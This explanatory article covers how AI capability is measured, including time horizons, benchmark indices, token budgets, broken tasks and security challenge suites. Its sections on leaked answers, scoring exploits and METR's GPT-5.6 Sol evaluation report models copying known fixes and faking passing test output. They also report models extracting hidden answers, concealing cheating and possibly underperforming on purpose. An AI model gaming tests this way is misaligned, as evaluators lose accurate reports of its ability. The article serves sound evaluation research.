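Some tasks separate strong solvers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each task a slope as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a task with difficulty 0 and slope 2, two systems with abilities of −1 and 1 have success chances of 12% and 88%. If the slope is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so a success is much weaker evidence of which system is stronger. A forensics challenge in which the solver has to guess where to look first might have a slope this low.

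*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) shows how much the choice of task matters. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. On a task that requires logical proofs, which a program checks, they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively. The proof task separates these models better, though this may be due to its greater difficulty as much as to a steeper slope.

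For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can add a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options. Capture-the-flag challenges with long flags don't need this parameter.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues use the same curve, but they don't estimate difficulty from the results of AI systems. They set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time it takes people, which leaves only two numbers to estimate for each system. With logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is a doubling of time, the formula is:

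P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

The horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The ability estimate is therefore a length of time, which is easier to interpret than a score such as 0.59.

METR calculates it in three steps:

1. It runs each system about eight times on each task and records every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task gives a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.
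2. It reduces the influence of groups of similar tasks. A task from a family of *n* tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine variants of one puzzle count as three tasks in total.
3. It fits the curve to each system's results and finds the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

METR's formula has one slope per system, whereas the two-parameter model has one per task. This leaves fewer values to estimate, because METR has far more tasks than systems. It also means that testing a new system doesn't change the horizons of the others.

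Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 8-minute task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the natural logarithm of the odds of success is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the chance of success is about 86%. A 512-minute task is three doublings longer, so the chance is about 14%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is about 2.3 doublings shorter than 64 minutes, or about 13 minutes.

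The table compares this system with one that has the same 50% horizon but a slope twice as steep.

| Slope per doubling | Success on 8-minute tasks | Success on 64-minute tasks | Success on 512-minute tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 86% | 50% | 14% | 13 minutes |
| 1.2 | 97% | 50% | 3% | 29 minutes |

The second system is more reliable on short tasks and less likely to succeed on very long ones. Real systems have been closer to the first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al.) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

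By the same arithmetic, the first system's 95% horizon would be about two minutes, but this figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues say they can't confidently measure horizons at such high success rates. Doing so would require very many tasks with almost no errors. If a scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers to 5% of the tasks, even a perfect system could not score above 95%.

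A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes explicit that METR's calculation doesn't include the time the AI system takes. A system might finish a 64-minute task in five minutes or need three hours. It may also fail tasks that take people less than 64 minutes. The first system in the table fails one in seven 8-minute tasks.

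Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted several versions of the curve to some of the task families and tested the predictions on the rest. On 11 of 12 measures, one slope shared by all the models predicted better than a separate slope for each model, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope is noise. If all models have the same slope, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is also the same, so the 80% horizon adds no information to the 50% horizon about how reliable a particular model is.

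They also checked whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It does over most of the range, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The way METR times people may partly explain this. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

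Allowing for this flat stretch improved the predictions mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and made almost no difference for the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale, without converting it to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons therefore seem to rank models well by ability, but a horizon between 2 and 30 minutes is less reliable as a measure of how long a task the model can do.

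### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR can compare systems because it gives them the same timed tasks. Most published results are less orderly, since developers tend to test older models on benchmarks that are now too easy and newer models on harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the Epoch Capabilities Index puts such models on one scale. The formula is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of individual tasks:

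score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's score on a benchmark is the proportion of questions it answers correctly. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from very easy to very hard.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose there are three benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. An older model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the medium one. By the formula, the medium benchmark is two units harder than the easy one, and the older model's capability equals the medium benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the medium benchmark and 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units harder than the medium one, and the newer model is two units more capable than the older one. The formula also predicts the missing scores,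 about 12% for the older model on the hard benchmark and about 98% for the newer model on the easy one.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the benchmarks together. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once.

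Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about what a word refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, which are fairly close because the benchmark is easy for both models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, it would predict 1.5% and 50%. Epoch AI's published values look different because it rescales them.

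Capabilities on this scale also predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), with each increase of 0.19 corresponding to a doubling of the time horizon. This is some evidence that the two methods measure related things, but it is weaker than it looks, because newer models tend to score higher on both and any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated.

The index is more relevant than a single suite to the claim that a system is better across many kinds of task, but its results depend on which benchmarks are available. Ho and colleagues think theirs are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. Some scores also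 come from outside sources that tested different models with different software. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability.

### Why the error grows near the top of the scale

How precise an ability estimate can be depends on how informative the tasks are. In the two-parameter model, the information that one task gives about a system's ability is:

information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

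The information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is at best 1 / √(total information). For tasks of equal slope, information is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the system's chance of success. This product is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at 90% and to 0.02 at 98%, because the result is more predictable. An evaluator would need about 13 tasks that a system solves 98% of the time to get as much information as from one task of equal slope that it solves half the time.

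Suppose a suite has 100 independent tasks of 64 minutes each, and the slope is known to be 0.6 per doubling. A system that solves 50 of them has an estimated horizon of 64 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41 to 101 minutes. A system that solves 98 has an estimated horizon of about 96 hours, with an interval from about 19 to 480 hours. The upper limit is 2.5 times the lower limit for the first system and 25 times for the second. Even the second system's wide interval assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the longest task in the suite. A system that solves all 100 tasks has no finite estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect result more probable.

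METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of the same problem. Kwa and colleagues calculated such intervals by resampling their data 10,000 times, drawing first task families, then tasks within them and then individual attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

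Repeating a task improves an ability estimate less than adding a new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on all its attempts at a task or failed on all of them. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Eight attempts at one security challenge are therefore much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of eight challenges.

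Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one system. If a suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every system's horizon will be too long, but the order of the systems may still be right. A fixed suite is therefore better for showing that a system has improved on its predecessor than for establishing its exact level.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two kinds of saturation. In "ceiling saturation", the best two or three models score around 95% or more. In "discriminative saturation", most models score above 90%. They think only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark useless, since a school exam can still be useful when a few pupils get top marks. That is reasonable for ranking models in general, but ceiling saturation is already a serious problem for an evaluator who needs to know whether the newest and strongest system is dangerous.

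### Choosing tasks during the test

An evaluator can use the information formula to get a good estimate from fewer tasks. The test starts with a task of medium difficulty. After each result, the evaluator updates the ability estimate and picks the task that provides the most information at that level. If all slopes are equal, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. For example, a system that has just solved a one-hour task would get a longer one next, and the evaluator would skip the five-minute tasks.

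Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested a more elaborate version that estimates one general ability and several narrower ones. They collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 questions from 27 datasets. In each trial, they used 55 of the models to estimate the properties of the questions and treated the other ten as new. After 16 questions, they could predict a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Increasing the number of questions to 128 reduced the error only modestly, to less than 6 points.

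The number of questions is a poor guide to cost, because some questions need far more text than others. With GPT-4o, one kind of question about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use, and chose the questions with the highest ratio. This cut the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

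The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, although a preliminary check suggests that the method works for them too. Adaptive selection could save even more time on security challenges, where one attempt may run for hours. But the evaluator has to know how difficult each challenge is beforehand, and difficulty is least certain for the hardest ones.

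Adaptive selection also makes the percentage correct useless, since every system solves roughly half of its tasks. A weak system and a strong one may have no tasks in common, so any comparison between them depends entirely on the difficulty estimates. If a few hard tasks are easier than their ratings, only the strong systems will attempt them, and only those systems' ability estimates will be too high.

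## Running the test so that the score reflects ability

An ability estimate is based on a system's successes and failures, so it will be too low if the system fails tasks it can do, and too high if it passes tasks without the ability they are meant to test. Evaluators can reduce both errors by setting up the test carefully, reading the records of what the system did, and checking the tasks.

### Token budgets

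Evaluators usually limit how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. This token budget keeps costs predictable, but an attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the model was about to find the flag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this problem with Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on leading models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Models can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so both organisations also used tools that helped them keep track of their earlier work.

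Success rates rose with the token budget for all the models, but newer models gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens.

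Attempts at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them.

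The effect is smaller in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow. The extra budget added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions, and 11.7 on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, although they used only 12 problems from FrontierMath. It added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens. But it also added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with a usual budget of only 16,000 tokens.

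On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models examined were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on ability. A small budget can also hide progress between generations, because newer models tend to benefit more from large budgets. This weakens claim 2, that a system is better than its predecessor, unless the evaluator compares the two over a wide range of budgets.

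A system that reaches its limit might have failed even with a larger one. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts at building simulations, and in 32 of 62 after the researchers doubled its budget. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly exhausted its budget and hardly improved on Cybench with a much larger one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) adds that managing a budget is a capability too. Running out of tokens is a real failure if the system will face the same limit in use, but not if a determined attacker could pay for more.

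Evaluators can show the effect of the budget without repeating the whole test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs by security agents and counts how many would have succeeded under lower budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the highest budget, the evaluator has not found the system's limit.

Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 20 attempts at $2 each produce one success, 20 at $10 produce six, and 20 at $40 produce seven. The cost per success is $40, $33 and $114, respectively. The middle budget is the most economical, but the largest one reveals more ability, which matters if the evaluator worries about a well-funded attacker.

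### The harness and the number of attempts

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three openly available models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harness was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could not have raised their scores much. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

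A harness can also affect scores through the number of tokens it uses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. With a tight token budget, the second harness would have produced more failures. Simple technical faults can also lower scores. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a software component with a different version of a program than the grader used, so the grader crashed and the attempts counted as failures.

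The number of attempts changes what a score means. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a task, five independent attempts give it a 41% chance of at least one success. Its chance of at least two successes, which McFadyen and colleagues require before they count a task as within a model's reach, is only 8%. In practice, repeated attempts at a task are not independent, so they raise the chance of at least one success by less than this calculation suggests. One success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but an employer needs a system that works nearly every time.

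A system may also be able to submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further answers added 9.3 percentage points to the success rate when the models weren't told whether their earlier answers were right, and 25.2 points when they were. Real users often can't provide this feedback, and it helps less when the answer is a long, unguessable flag.

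### Refusals and safety filters

Even if a model would attempt a hacking task, a separate safety filter may block the request before the model can answer. Like a refusal, a blocked request can look like a lack of skill in the final score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research questions, concludes that refusals are better understood as a property of the route users take to reach a model than of the model itself. Nine of the 18 models gave partial answers to some sensitive questions, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

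Safety filters may also affect rankings. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity. They say that filters lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They therefore publish a second ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, the three fields in which filters sometimes intervened.

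In *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the Turkish technology site Tamindir reports that Opus 5.5 led the full ranking with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. GPT-6 Astra came first without the three fields.

This doesn't prove that filters caused the change, because leaving out three fields also removes any real differences in ability in those fields. GPT-6 Astra might rank lower in biology even without a filter. A better test would run the same model on the same tasks with and without its filters. Developers can allow this by giving evaluators special access. For example, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, presumably without the usual safeguards. The unfiltered score better measures what the model can do, while the filtered score measures what customers can get from the product.

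A model could also fail on purpose, which would lower its score without leaving a refusal for the evaluator to count.

### Leaked answers

Many programming benchmarks use real bugs that people have already fixed. The system has to repair the old version of the program, and hidden tests check the result. The original fix is usually public, so it may be in the system's training data, or the system may be able to find it during the test.

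OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that tasks from the benchmark leaked into models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about this setting in training, from the software's release notes.

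Systems can also find answers during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor used an AI auditor to review the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the programs' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

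The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points that Opus 4.8 first scored, but the score fell by only 14. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues had a similar result with a leading model that copied solutions to 351 tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. A copied answer therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task itself.

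Evaluators can't correct for leaks by subtracting a standard amount. For Claude Opus 4.6, Jain found a difference of less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro, whereas *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a drop from 57.5% to 50.6% after researchers removed the leaked history. The wording of instructions may partly explain why these results differ. Jain saw more attempts to exploit the test when Cursor told models to keep working without stopping.

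An unexpected jump in one score can be a sign that the score doesn't reflect ability. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend but made no similar gain on other benchmarks. The company found that the model could extract the answers from history left in the task files.

### Exploiting the scoring system

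A system can also tamper with the scoring. Dan and colleagues point out that SWE-Bench Pro originally graded each solution on the same simulated computer the agent had just used. An agent could leave the bug in place, replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", and get full marks. In the researchers' own runs, several models forged software packages that they could not download. The researchers now copy the agent's changes to a fresh computer and grade them there, so forgeries outside those changes no longer work.

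NIST, the US standards agency, explains that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, can teach it to exploit loopholes, known as "reward hacking". Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore need to read the transcripts or have another model read them.

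A system taking a security test may steal the flag by breaking into the evaluator's own computer, which also takes security skill. Such a system may be very capable, but it has not done the task whose difficulty the evaluator rated. Counting the break-in as an ordinary success would therefore distort the ability estimate, but the evaluator should still report it.

### Three time horizons for one model

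METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

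| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

To see how these differences arise, suppose a system attempts ten tasks that each take people eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the corresponding horizons are about 5, 11 and 21 hours.

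METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, or too high, if METR missed some of the cheating. For the highest, METR counted finding a loophole as completing the task, and the result is far beyond the range that its suite can measure reliably.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the lower end. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative, since a model could be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds difficult.

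METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. Cursor did this for leaked answers, as did Dan and colleagues, so they could measure what the model would do without the leaks instead of assuming it. But a new loophole may appear with the next model, so evaluators still have to read the new transcripts.

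### Broken tasks

Some tasks give the wrong result even when the system behaves properly. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

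OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the selected tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected correct alternatives. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could properly solve those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so a score of 80.9% would be close to the limit. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions. The audit is much less informative about the other 362 tasks, where lenient tests might have accepted incomplete solutions.

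OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
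- Five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 (34.1%).

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. This figure is a share of all the public tasks, unlike the earlier figure of 59.4%. The estimate could be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no detailed review.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files used for grading. The faults made tests reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. One task asked for a list of installed programs, and its tests rejected "Sample.app" because they required "Sample". Another task's tests covered only error cases, so they would have accepted a storage function that stored nothing.

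The researchers checked a correction to the instructions by having an engineer who had not seen the original task solve it from the new text alone. Of 27 such tasks, 18 had not been solved by any system they tested before the corrections. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15. Most of the failures on these tasks had therefore come from the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

Broken tasks are especially harmful in a graded suite because they can look like the hardest ones. An evaluator who rates difficulty by how often models fail will give an impossible task the highest rating. Progress will then seem to stop just below it, even if the systems could solve much harder tasks that work properly.

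### What a test report needs to state

Readers can interpret a score only if the evaluator reports how the test could have produced false failures and false successes. A useful report covers:

- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether success was still rising at the highest budget.
- **Harness:** its version, the tools it provided, and what the system could reach on the internet.
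- **Attempts:** the number per task, how the evaluator combined them, and whether the system learned that an answer was wrong.
- **Refusals:** how many attempts ended in a refusal or a blocked request, and which safety filters were active.
- **Transcript review:** how many transcripts the evaluator checked, what counted as cheating, and how the score changes if cheating counts differently.
- **Task audit:** which tasks the evaluator checked, how it chose them, how many were faulty, and whether anyone had solved each task properly.

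Suppose a system solves eight of ten security challenges. The transcripts show that it found one flag in a file the evaluator had left behind by mistake. It refused one of the two challenges it failed, and an audit shows that the other was impossible because a server was not running. That leaves seven genuine successes and no genuine failures. The test therefore never reached the limit of the system's ability, although a score of eight out of ten suggests that it did.

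## Security challenges as a graded test

When a system solves every fair task in a suite, evaluators need harder ones, and in computer security they have been able to keep adding them. The challenges range from puzzles that take people a few minutes to simulated company networks that an attacker has to cross in dozens of steps. A program can usually check the result. In one Cybench challenge, the files the system can read contain only a dummy flag, and the system has to break into a simulated server to get the real one.

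Evaluators can also write new challenges and keep them private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The results are useful even if they don't measure general intelligence, because a system that can break into computers is dangerous in itself. AISI tracks this skill to help governments prepare.

In the usual format, the solver knows that a solution exists because the challenge writer planted a flaw to find. This is a built-in weakness, since an attacker facing a real network can't be sure there is a way in.

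### Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 challenges from four security competitions for *Cybench*. They chose professional-level competitions because earlier benchmarks had used challenges for school and university students. They also chose competitions from 2022 to 2024 so that models were less likely to have trained on the solutions. The first human team to solve the easiest challenge took 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes.

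When the benchmark came out in August 2024, the models' limit was unusually clear. Without hints, most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded, but no model solved a challenge that had taken the first team to solve it more than 11 minutes. The hardest challenge had taken people 136 times as long as the hardest one a model solved. Zhang and colleagues later compared eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges, seven of the 40, and Llama 3 70B solved the fewest, two.

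A system that fails a challenge may still have completed most of the steps, so the researchers split some challenges into subtasks, each a question with a short answer. In one challenge with a flawed login page, the system must first name the file that contains the account details and finally give the flag. GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, but couldn't identify the file that contained the flaw.

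Counting subtasks changed the ranking. OpenAI's o1-preview got the most subtasks right (46.8%) but solved only 10% of the challenges without hints. Partial credit can reveal progress that counting only solved challenges would miss. But each subtask question directs the system towards the next step, and working out what to look for is a large part of a real attack.

The best scores on Cybench can't rise much further. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that they rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, most sharply in the second half of 2025. Some of these scores come from developers' own reports and cover only a subset of the challenges, so 82% doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved 33 of the original 40.

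Test conditions have changed too. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one chance to submit an answer, but *Beyond Success Rate*, which used a 39-challenge version in July 2026, allowed three. The competitions have also published their challenges and detailed solutions, and newer models may have trained on them. A high score on Cybench is now weak evidence of what a leading model could do with an unfamiliar challenge.

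### Irregular's private challenges

Irregular avoids the problem of published solutions by keeping its Atomic Tasks private. Each task tests a basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or a network protocol. Irregular uses its SOLVE method to grade the tasks as easy, medium or hard. Hard tasks require an advanced or expert researcher, who may have to combine several flaws into one working attack.

Leading models improved steadily on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On the hard tasks, they scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Steady gains in ability can produce a jump like this. Under the one-parameter model, a system whose ability rises one unit at a time could score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and then 73% on tasks of the same difficulty. Scores rise most while ability is close to the tasks' difficulty.

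Irregular's figures average several models at each date, and the harness changed between measurements. The figures are good evidence of what the leading systems could do at each date, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the models alone. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated even the hard tasks.

### Time horizons for security tasks

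AISI has its own collection of self-contained security tasks, called the narrow suite. It grades the tasks from "technical non-expert" (someone like a data analyst who knows little about security) to "expert", and records how long each one takes a human. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the other times are experts' estimates.

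AISI reports the time horizon at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

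Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but the suite had few hard tasks left to test them with. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Without the limit, the systems succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the test usable by lowering their success rates, so the resulting horizons are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

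A long task isn't necessarily hard for AI. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI reported in April 2026 that a second developer's model had solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Yet the models had almost no trouble with the longest tasks. The expert-level tasks may require rarer knowledge, or the expert-level and long-task results may come from different sets of tasks.

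Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia, also estimated time horizons for security. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, its study used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. With a limit of 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take experts about three hours. When Lyptus raised the limit to 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent doubling time Lyptus estimated, the same increase would take about ten months of progress.

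Professionals took part, but they didn't time every task. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of the timings, has expert times for only 36 of 127 short command-writing tasks.

The study grew out of a note that Sean Peters, a software engineer, published in July 2025. For the note, he estimated most of the human times himself with help from AI, and each model attempted each task once. According to the Manifund page for one of his grants, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, two grants led to the founding of Lyptus and paid about $70,000 towards the study, of which about $10,000 went to the expert participants.

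The table lists these estimates alongside one from *Cyber Apocalypse*, a March 2025 security competition with an AI track. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) calculated that horizon estimate from the results of four AI agents and the human teams.

| Source | Success rate | Source of human times | Horizon of the best systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
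| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 50% | Median competition participant | About 1 hour | None given |
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Mostly his own estimates, plus first solve times | 6 minutes | About 5 months since 2019 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Expert timings and estimates | Too varied in date to compare; 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | Professionals' timings and estimates | About 3 hours | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

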